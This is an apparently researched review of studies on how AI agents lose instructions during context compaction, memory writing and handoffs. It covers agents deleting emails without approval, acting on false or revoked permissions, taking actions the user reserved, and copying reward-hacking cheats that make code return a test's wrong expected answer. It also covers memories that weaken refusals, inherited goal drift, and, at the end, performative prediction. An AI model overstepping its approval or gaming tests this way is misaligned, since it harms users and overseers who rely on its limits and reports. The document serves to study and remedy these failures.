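Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation of the cause is Yue's own interpretation. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

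A controlled version of the case supports her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 100 sessions in which an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an older model, had to suggest emails to delete but wait for approval before acting. It deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when a message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction to wait. The agent deleted emails in 8% of the sessions where the summary kept the instruction and in 37% of the others. When the instruction was repeated after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. One reason may be that a summary can also change the task itself. In one session, the summary changed "suggest deletions" to "delete promotional and spam emails."

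Summaries lose some kinds of instruction much more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. The next summary dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of the instructions about how to work, and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover a feature requirement from half-finished code, but not an instruction like "don't touch the billing module", which leaves no trace in the files.

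In a separate test, agents had to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. Although the summary prompt asked for constraints, the first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7. The missing rules don't explain when agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first summary.

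Salle and colleagues found that 81% of all instructions survived in the real sessions, but Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%. The lower figure comes mostly from small models and from instructions the researchers had inserted into long, unrelated conversations. In Wang and colleagues' tests, keeping such instructions in a separate list and adding that list to each summary raised survival to over 90%.

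### A decision nobody made

Records can also gain authority. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Philip Ward (2026) describes reading an agent's reasoning as it worked and finding a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. The line came from a document that an earlier agent had saved for later ones, and the current agent couldn't say where the claim came from. Ward corrected it, but he noticed only because he happened to be reading, and the same thing has happened a few times.

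Ward suggests that agents naturally describe joint work in phrases like "we decided" and "you approved." A later agent might question a fact that looks out of date, but it defers to a decision attributed to a person. He has no log showing how the false line arose, so this explanation is a guess.

Experiments make it plausible that permissions and decisions change when agents record them. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories for *When Memory Becomes Authority*. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim or decision directly. In the other, it comes only from a tool, an outside document or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. A model then condenses each history into memories.

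The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory gave a claim more authority than its source had, for example by turning an assistant's suggestion into a user's decision. The remaining combination recorded no claims that the user hadn't adopted. On average, models recorded 26% of such claims, and about two thirds of those gained authority. When the researchers made models record these claims, 56% gained authority. Adding an instruction to record who made each claim and whether the user had agreed cut this to 10%.

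Labeling each stored memory with its source worked even better. In a test that ran from conversation to action, the labels cut unauthorized actions from 16.9% to zero. Agents completed about 40% of the authorized tasks with or without the labels.

### How a narrowed permission grows back

Permissions also change over time, so agents have to update their memory of them. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, built a test of this called EAL-BENCH. A writer model reads a company's messages in blocks and keeps a memory of who may do what. An executor model later receives a request and that memory, but not the original messages, and must carry out the request, ask for approval or decline. The right answer is determined by a hidden ledger, an ordinary program that replays only the valid grants and changes. The requests come in pairs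 that differ in one detail, such as the amount, so one is authorized and the other isn't. Nobody in the messages is trying to deceive the agents.

In one case, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from the caterer TableWorks, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing system lists TableWorks under lunches and reception refreshments. The entry can't authorize spending, but the agent that records permissions widens the stored permission to match it. When a $6,000 order for reception refreshments arrives, the agent that carries out purchases places it.

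Let $S$ be the true state of the permissions, $M$ the memory, and $a$ the action that request $q$ asks for. $A(S,a)$ equals 1 if the ledger authorizes the action, and $A_M(M,a)$ equals 1 if the memory appears to. Then

$$F = \mathbf{1}\{A(S,a)=0 \;\text{and}\; A_M(M,a)=1\}, \qquad G = \mathbf{1}\{E(M,q)=a\}.$$

$F$ equals 1 when the memory holds false authority for the action, and $G$ equals 1 when the executor $E$ carries the action out. Among unauthorized requests,

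$$P(F=1,\,G=1) = P(F=1)\times P(G=1 \mid F=1).$$

The first factor measures how often false authority forms, and the second measures how often the executor then acts on it. In the catering order, $F=1$ and $G=1$.

Cerruti and colleagues tested seven writers and two executors on purchasing, cybersecurity and securities trading. The table averages the results across the three areas. A structured memory has fixed fields for details such as the supplier, the limit and the expiry date. In step-by-step updating, the writer receives only its previous memory and the newest block.

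| Memory | Unauthorized requests carried out | Authorized requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Text, written in one pass | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Text, updated step by step | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured, written in one pass | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured, updated step by step | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured, rebuilt every three blocks | 4.3% | 96.0% |
| Structured, with an added instruction to the writer | 13.5% | 92.2% |

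Structured fields make a memory easier to check, but they didn't keep it correct. With step-by-step updates, text memory led to fewer unauthorized actions but also blocked more authorized ones, because the system discarded about half of its updates for exceeding the size limit.

When a structured memory contained false authority, executors acted on it in 99.0% of 390 trials. When the researchers replaced it with a correct memory and changed nothing else, the executors took the unauthorized action in one of 390 trials. Neither executor had made a mistake in earlier tests with correct memories, and swapping one for the other changed the rate of unauthorized actions by less than one percentage point. Choosing a more obedient executor would therefore help very little, because both were already following the only record they had.

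Nearly all the errors in purchasing and trading happened the same way as in the catering case. A colleague or a computer system restated an old permission, and the writer mistook this for a change. To isolate this effect, Cerruti and colleagues generated purchasing histories that differed only in how often later messages repeated the old permission. Memories wrongly recorded authority for 0.5% of unauthorized requests when the permission was never repeated, 17.5% when it was repeated twice, and 13.4% when it was repeated four times.

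In cybersecurity, the usual cause of unauthorized actions was a failed update. An officer would replace the whole list of permissions, but the writer's new version would be too long or malformed, so the system would keep the old list. In a smaller test, doubling the space for the memory cut unauthorized actions in cybersecurity from 12.5% to 1.6%.

### How a refusal becomes a permission

A working agent also logs its own actions, and its memory may draw on that log. To test this loop, Cerruti and colleagues added a line to the history after each request, describing what the executor had done. The writer updated the memory from that line before the next request. A control started from the same memories and had as many updates, but its added lines did not describe the agent's actions. Both versions went through their requests three times.

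In one run, the executor received an unauthorized $5,700 order for coffee service and correctly passed it on for approval. The log line recorded the referral and the order's details. The writer then created an active permission for exactly that buyer, supplier, category and amount, citing only the log line. The mistake is easy to make because a record of a refused request contains nearly everything that a record of an approved one does.

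Writers created 171 permissions that cited only the agent's own log, compared with 4 in the control. Three models judged the failures and attributed nearly all of those that entered through the log to the same error, misreading an escalation, a refusal or a completed order as a grant of permission.

| Area | Authorized requests carried out: start | Own log | Control | Unauthorized requests carried out: start | Own log | Control |
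|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 97.0% | 63.5% | 72.6% | 26.4% | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 87.9% | 62.9% | 87.7% | 10.4% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Trading | 96.9% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 43.5% | 42.9% | 42.6% |

The loop harmed legitimate work more than security. By the third round, agents that learned from their own log carried out 14.3 percentage points fewer authorized requests than the control (95% interval 10.8 to 17.8) and 2.7 points more unauthorized ones (0.7 to 4.6). The gap in authorized requests had been 3.8 points in the first round and 11.4 in the second. In purchasing, most of the decline would have happened without the loop, because repeated updating alone lowered the control's rate by 24 points.

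In cybersecurity, some genuine permissions disappeared from memories, which held an average of 7.8 at the start and 4.4 at the end, compared with 5.8 in the control. The researchers haven't traced which log lines caused the loss.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy was a one-sentence instruction to the writer to record only permissions that an authorized approver had granted. It cut the rate of unauthorized actions from 26.6% to 8.5% in purchasing and from 45.9% to 11.8% in trading, without reducing authorized work. In cybersecurity it raised the rate from 10.5% to 20.4%, because writers with the instruction produced more updates that the system rejected. Cerruti and colleagues don't know why. In the closed loop, the instruction prevented 91% of the permissions drawn from the agent's own log but didn't restore the lost authorized work.

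Two stricter remedies blocked much legitimate work. One deleted any permission that cited a source without the power to grant it. Across all requests, this cut unauthorized actions from 23.5% to 7.3%. It also cut authorized actions from 93.1% to 53.2%, because many valid permissions also cited a colleague's message. In the other remedy, the writer reported only what had changed, and a program then applied the changes. Unauthorized actions fell to 9.3% and authorized ones to 68.6%, mainly because writers missed changes.

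Rebuilding the memory worked best. Every three blocks, the writer discarded it and wrote a new one from the full history. This cut unauthorized actions to an average of 4.3% without reducing authorized work, though the writer had to read 1.2 to 3 times as much text.

The average depends on when the rebuilds happen, however. The trading histories all ended on a rebuild, which makes the result look better. In purchasing histories of six blocks, with misleading messages in the last two, the rate of unauthorized actions was 2.5% after a rebuild at the end. The rate was 48.1% when a rebuild at block four was followed by two ordinary updates, and 38.0% with no rebuild, though the difference between those two rates could be chance. A company can't know when misleading messages will arrive, but it could rebuild the relevant permissions just before an important action.

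Giving executors the full history instead of the memory was less reliable. They then carried out none of the unauthorized requests in purchasing, but 13.0% of those in trading and 33.6% of those in cybersecurity. The histories in EAL-BENCH are synthetic, with one clearly identified kind of approver in each area. Real approvals are often vaguer, so the benchmark can't show how common these errors are in companies.

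### Revoking a permission

Even a correct list of current permissions may leave out where each permission came from, which can matter later. In an example from *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), an agent has permission to export data, and the organization then revokes the authority of the agent's manager. The agent's permission should lapse if it came only through the manager, but stand if the organization had also authorized the agent directly. Before the revocation, a list of who may do what is the same in both cases.

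The number of such hidden differences grows quickly. Suppose an owner authorizes the first of $N$ agents and each agent authorizes the next. The owner or any agent may also have directly authorized someone further down the chain. There are $N(N-1)/2$ possible extra grants of this kind. None of them changes who has access today, but each can decide who keeps it after a revocation. One list of permissions is therefore compatible with at least

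$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

histories that require different decisions later. For ten agents, that is about 35 trillion. Recording which history is the true one takes only 45 yes-or-no entries, so storage is no obstacle. The danger is that a model tidying the memory will see those entries as redundant.

Recording that a policy has been revoked helps only if the memory system's search takes the revocation into account. Murshed found that some memory systems return facts they have marked as outdated. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, found the same problem with revoked policies, which they stored together with their replacements. On Graphiti, and on Mem0 with its standard filter for expired records switched off, the search ranked the revoked policy first in all nine scenarios. Nine models then took the action that the revoked policy wrongly permitted, such as sending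 personal data to outside vendors, in 43.1% of trials.

Filtering out revoked records reduced this to zero. Telling the models to ignore superseded rules reduced it only to 37.2%, because nothing in their context showed which rule was old. But the filter works only if revoked records are marked correctly, and when the researchers announced the changes in ordinary text, three of the five systems tested never recorded a revocation.

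### Instructions passed down a chain

Permissions can also change when one agent delegates work to another, even without a memory store, because the first agent's message becomes part of the second agent's context. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on 600 office tasks in which the user asked for preparation but reserved the final step. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter without faxing it, although it had the tool to do both.

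A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 2.7% for teams with one level of supervision and 19.8% for teams with three. Networks of equal agents stayed below 1%, even with eight members. Deeper hierarchies also finished more of the required work, up from 93.9% to 98.6% of tasks, so a company that measured only completion would choose the riskiest design.

More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, where the lead agent restates the user's request. Teams with more levels didn't lose restrictions more often, but their agents more often did what a lost restriction had prohibited. Deeper teams also differed in size and number of tool calls, so depth may not fully explain the difference.

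A team that mixed two models did worse than teams using either model alone. Hierarchies using only GPT-5.6 Sol took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks, and those using only the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano did so in 9.4%. With Sol leading and Nano doing the work, the figure was 24.9%, which testing the two models separately would not have revealed. As a leader, Sol often left out or weakened the restriction, but as a worker it usually held back anyway, and Nano didn't. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this kind of failure constraint drift, in which each agent can look compliant while the restriction no longer governs the action that matters.

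Xu and colleagues compared two remedies. The first checked every action against a policy drawn from the user's original request and stored outside the team. It reduced reserved actions in all six model combinations and lowered completion by 1.6 percentage points. The tests approved every confirmation request automatically, so they didn't account for the user's time. The second remedy had each agent pass on a policy that the next could narrow but never widen. This eliminated reserved actions but lowered completion by up to 36.3 points, because agents narrowed the policy far more than the user had.

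Checking against the original request took little effort because the user's instructions never changed. In EAL-BENCH, the permissions kept changing, so the system had to work out the current rules from many messages instead of checking a single request.

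## How habits and goals pass from one agent to the next

An agent can pick up a habit from records that contain no permission, rule or instruction. Suppose the wholesaler's agents must phone a customer before closing a complaint. One agent skips the call and writes "resolved," and the ticketing system accepts the entry. A later agent looks up how to handle a complaint and finds this ticket, with no sign that anyone objected. Its instructions still require the call, but the example in its context shows a complaint closed without one. A search for false permissions would find nothing to delete, because no agent wrote that the call was optional.

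### Copying a cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that no honest agent could pass. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In each problem, one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test cases, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

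Vaid ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, fixing each design and its predictions in advance. About four fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, which was labeled accepted if it had passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

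Seeing a cheat doesn't explain the whole difference between 7% and 94%. The teams were also told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and when agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The cheats in these teams also arose spontaneously, and a problem that led one agent to cheat probably made its teammates more likely to cheat too. A cleaner comparison used prepared records that differed in how many accepted cheats they contained.

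| Model | No cheats in record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the effect came from a single example of cheating in the record. The example could have worked as permission, by showing that the system tolerates cheating, or as a method, by showing code that passes where every correct program fails. Vaid found evidence for both. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. A rejection removes the approval, but later agents can still see the working code. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected code from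 the record would stop the spread.

The habit of cheating carried over to new tasks mainly within a single conversation. When agents went on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap small enough to be chance. This is fairly reassuring for a company's memory store, because saved examples of cheating seem more dangerous than notes by an agent that once saw one.

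Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors. No labels showed whether the system had accepted the code. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this gap may come from some problems being easier to cheat on, which would produce both more cheats and more cheating neighbors. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

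Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. An older Claude model did much worse in a different experiment.

### When cheating grows along a chain

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models on coding tasks with flawed grading until the models cheated. They then showed these models' programs to agents without this training, as examples of a teammate's work on other tasks. After ten examples from the more influential cheating model, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were confirmed cheats, as were 76.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 17.4% of Claude Opus 5's and 0.4% of GPT-5.5's. Many small models also stayed near zero, but a low rate can mean that a model could not carry out the cheat.

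GPT-5.5 was more likely to cheat after a failure. When its first attempt failed and it received an error report, it then cheated in 24.9% of cases. A company that tests only first attempts would miss this.

Hu and colleagues also passed programs along chains of agents, with the original cheater taking part only in the first step. Let $h_t$ be the share of cheats among the passing programs at step $t$. The next agent sees $k$ of these programs, drawn at random. If cheats are rare, the chance that one of the $k$ is a cheat is about $k h_t$. Let $a$ be the probability that an agent that sees one cheat produces a cheat itself, and $s$ the probability that an agent that sees none solves the task honestly. Then

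$$h_{t+1} \approx \frac{k a}{s}\, h_t,$$

so cheating spreads when $ka > s$ and dies out when $ka < s$. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, it spreads if agents solve fewer than half of their tasks honestly. Company search doesn't draw records at random, so the formula is better for seeing which way each factor pushes than for forecasting.

The experiments fit this pattern. Across the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On tasks that a model solved at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Along those chains, code comments justifying the cheat became more common and more persuasive. Cheating also passed through written plans and shared memory.

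Agents can give a cheater more influence without copying it. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating model assign each task to one of four coders based on their past results. Several coordinators chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model, because the cheater's record of passed tests looked better. The cheater then produces more of the code that other agents read.

In most of these experiments, researchers supplied the bad example. But *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) and *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describe agents that breached another company in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. According to both, the agents had built on one another's messages in shared storage, including a false belief about how their work would be judged.

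### How memories of success weaken refusals

An agent can also become less safe by remembering work it did honestly and well. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B fixed software bugs over three rounds, with no harmful requests among them, and saved lessons about what had worked. Before it had these lessons, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With them in its context, it refused 54.4% and produced harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

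The lessons also made the prompt longer, and the added length alone might distract a model from its safety training. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by replacing the memories with extra description of equal length. The table shows how often agents carried out harmful requests in a web browser. All the memories came from harmless tasks.

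| Model | Before | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains little of the rise, so the content of the memories must matter. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a collection of completed tasks gives an agent examples of how to proceed but none of when to stop. Retrieving more memories at once made agents less safe, which fits this explanation.

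However, some of the change is a gain in skill. The researchers reviewed household tasks where an agent had gone from safe to unsafe, and attributed 18% to 39% of the cases, depending on the model, mainly to memories that helped the agent format its output correctly. Those agents had seemed safe partly because they couldn't complete the task.

Adding memories of refusals reduced unsafe behavior, but agents completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too much. A memory store that keeps only successful runs will contain few refusals unless proper refusals count as successes. The strict filters that improved accuracy in earlier experiments could therefore increase unsafe behavior.

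A habit can also start with a single event. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 customer-service conversations and tested the agent on ten requests after every tenth conversation. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This was one simulation with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, so it doesn't establish how often such changes happen.

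Hand-written histories that rewarded a bad shortcut had a similar effect on better models. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered a gunshot victim reassurance and breathing exercises because soothing replies had been well received before. The models made no unsafe choices without memory. When they had memory, telling them to use it for reference only and decide for themselves cut unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

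*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with copies that couldn't. The assistants that updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the fixed copies failed none, but these tests came from a search for ones that the fixed copy would pass and the updated one would fail. Across all 3,435 test versions tried during the search, the updated assistants failed 32% and the fixed copies failed 24%. These rates are a better guide, though the search still favored tests that would expose the updated assistants.

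In the 720 selected tests, the self-updating assistants also completed more tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. Some of the harm came from the same kind of change that produced this gain. For example, one assistant wrote a reusable tool that hid private details only if asked to, which might suit the original task but leak information in the next one. Failures were most common when assistants could change their tools.

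### Taking over another agent's goal

Long tasks often pass from one agent to another, and the new agent reads a transcript of what the previous one did. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents run a simulated investment fund with a set goal, such as maximizing profit. The agents also received messages promoting a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, and all of them drifted from the set goal to some extent.

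Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, which almost always kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had the same models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, after a run in which it had drifted. They measured drift as

$$D = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

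where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ the money in stocks that work against it. For a fully invested fund, $D$ is simply the share of money in the wrong stocks.

After the takeover, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the assigned goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason before acting, usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did fully return, though GPT-5-mini needed instructions stating explicitly that the goal covered stocks the fund already held.

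Some of this drift occurs because an agent leaves its predecessor's decisions in place, not because it adopts a new goal. In a harder version, agents had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. When other models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had failed to switch, most of them bought profitable stocks with new money but didn't sell the ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten steps. Similarly, an agent at a company could handle new orders correctly but leave its predecessor's prepayment demands in force.

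A model's own past can influence it in a similar way. Menon and colleagues changed the goal in an agent's instructions partway through a run but kept the earlier transcript. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Models that were better at following their standing instructions when a user's message contradicted them were not reliably better at resisting drift.

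Most models recovered in a second setting, where agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a hospital queue despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after taking over from an agent under that pressure. Recovery may have been easier because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Both experiments used few runs, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

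Whether an agent keeps a goal also depends on the goal itself. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on coding tasks where an instruction conflicted with a value such as security or privacy. The agents readily dropped instructions that worked against security or privacy but resisted pressure to give up those values. Violations tended to increase as the context filled up.

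### When agents resist or correct one another

In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), harmful goals spread less easily than harmless ones. One of six agents on a coding project tried to persuade the others of an idea, and the researchers counted an agent as converted only if its memory file argued for the idea. They used an automated search to select prompts that spread well. A prompt about protecting whales converted both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but one about AI dominance converted only Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also resisted the AI-dominance prompt. Agents with no task of their own were easier to convert, and a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune.

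In Vaid's experiments, warnings were much less effective once the system had approved a cheat. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82% did if it was labeled "accepted". With unlabeled records and one cheater, the number of agents that cheated fell from 61 of 80 without a warning to 12 with one warning and 2 with two. An honest agent's note in the record itself had almost no effect, so even a correct objection may fail if it is stored beside the approved cheat.

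A mistaken agent often stays wrong even when it is outnumbered by agents that haven't been misled. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that only 10% to 36% of agents that had received false information and began a group discussion with a wrong answer ended with the right one. For Llama-3.3, an older model, the share rose from 15% to 36% when the number of peers who hadn't received the false information increased from two to four. The other two models showed no clear benefit from a larger majority.

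Access to the truth also didn't ensure that group members voted for it. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), one member of a group gave false testimony and another gave true testimony. Of the members that at first had only the true account, 83% also had the false one by the next round, compared with 38% of those that first had only the false account and then also had the true one. Fewer than 45% of the members with both accounts voted for the truth.

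Groups did better when they could compare a teammate's words with visible results. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four agents running GPT-5.4-mini play a cooking game and secretly instructed one to misbehave about 30% of the time. The others identified that agent in at least 88% of games. They recovered best when it promised one thing and did another, often by doing its job themselves. They had more trouble when it put ingredients in inconvenient places, which showed up only as slow progress.

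In the first case, 61% of games included a message that named the culprit and described the problem, compared with 31% in the second. The two kinds of misbehavior also do different amounts of damage, so the messages may not explain the recovery. Telling agents to look harder for a culprit helped in the hardest case, but it cut the output of teams with no culprit by 37.5%.

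## When decisions change the facts recorded next

In most of the cases so far, an error was a mismatch between a record and the facts, so someone could find it by checking the facts. Checking no longer works when agents act on a false record and their actions make it true. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

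A prediction can also prompt actions that stop it from coming true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives contrasting hospital examples. If doctors expect a patient to die, they may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. If they expect a patient to be readmitted soon after discharge, they may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. The wholesaler's agents could have either effect. Harsh payment terms can drain the cash a customer needs to pay, while a reminder call can bring in a payment that an agent expected the customer to miss.

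Economists worried about this long before machine learning. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can account for the reaction and still come true, but they didn't show how to find such a forecast.

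### Stable and optimal predictions

Suppose the wholesaler has a large group of similar customers, and its agents record a single risk of default, $\theta$, for every customer in the group. The terms they offer depend on $\theta$, so the outcomes also depend on $\theta$. Perdomo and colleagues write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of outcomes that results from acting on $\theta$. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is fixed.

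A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how far a prediction was from an outcome $z$. With squared loss it is $(y-\theta)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the customer defaults and 0 otherwise. The performative risk of a record is its average loss on the outcomes that it brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A company rarely knows $D$, so it does the obvious thing. It uses a record for a while, looks at what happened, replaces the record with whatever would have fitted those outcomes best, and starts again:

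$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Researchers call this repeated retraining. Under squared loss, the new record is the default rate the company observed. A record is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, so it is the best fit to the outcomes it has produced. A record is performatively optimal if no other record has a lower performative risk, where each record's risk is measured on the outcomes that record would produce.

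The main theorem gives conditions under which retraining settles down. The distribution must be $\varepsilon$-sensitive, which means that changing the record by some amount shifts the outcomes by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much:

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

$W_1$ is a standard distance between distributions, and for default rates it is just the difference between the two rates. The loss must also be smooth, with its slope changing at most $\beta$ times as fast as the record or the data, and strongly convex, with an upward curvature of at least $\gamma$. If

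$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

retraining converges to a single stable point from any start, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that each condition is necessary, in the sense that retraining can fail to converge without it. For squared loss, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both equal 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. The outcomes must move less than the record does.

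A second theorem limits how far apart the stable point $\theta_{PS}$ and the optimal point $\theta_{PO}$ can be:

$$\lVert\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\rVert \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $L_z$ is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the outcome.

### A false record that fades

Suppose 20% of customers would default on the best terms, and the terms tighten smoothly as the recorded risk $\theta$ rises, so that the default rate is $0.2+0.4\theta$. Now an agent writes a false record of 0.9. The company offers strict terms and 56% of customers default, since $0.2+0.4\times0.9=0.56$. The agent updates the record to 0.56, the terms ease, and the next default rate is 42.4%, then 37.0%. Even if nobody notices the mistake, the record settles at 1/3, where the recorded and observed rates agree. Each round removes 60% of the remaining distance to 1/3.

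The record doesn't return to 20%, however. The other 13 percentage points come from the company's own reaction to the risk it has recorded. A record of 1/3 isn't optimal either. A customer defaults with probability $p=0.2+0.4\theta$, so

$$PR(\theta)=p(1-\theta)^2+(1-p)\theta^2=0.2+0.2\theta^2.$$

This is lowest at $\theta=0$, where it equals 0.200, compared with 0.222 at the stable point. The optimal record therefore states that nobody will default, although a fifth of the customers default. It is optimal because the generous terms it leads to make defaults rarer, and rare defaults are easier to predict. The theorem allows a distance of up to 0.4 between the two points, and the actual distance is 0.33.

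A somewhat stronger reaction makes the stable point much worse. With a default rate of $0.2+0.6\theta$, retraining still converges, this time to 0.5. But the performative risk is now $0.2+0.2\theta-0.2\theta^2$, which is highest at exactly 0.5. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that this can happen even when the loss is well behaved. For a class of problems that includes this one, the performative risk is sure to be convex, with no false valleys to trap a search for the lowest point, only if

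$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

That is half the limit for retraining. If a company's influence is between 0.5 and 1, its records can still converge, but to a bad answer.

Miller and colleagues propose minimizing the performative risk directly. The company first estimates how outcomes respond to its records, then picks the record that does best under that estimate. To make the estimate, it has to see outcomes under different records, for example by deliberately varying its terms. Retraining does not require this estimate. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stability is also easier to certify than optimality, so much of the literature uses it as a substitute.

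Even the optimal record may not be what the company wants. In the example with the stronger reaction, records of 0 and 1 have the same performative risk, 0.2, but the first leads to a default rate of 20% and the second to 80%. Squared loss is low when customers are predictable, whether or not they pay. A company that wants fewer defaults has to include them in the loss.

### A false record that comes true

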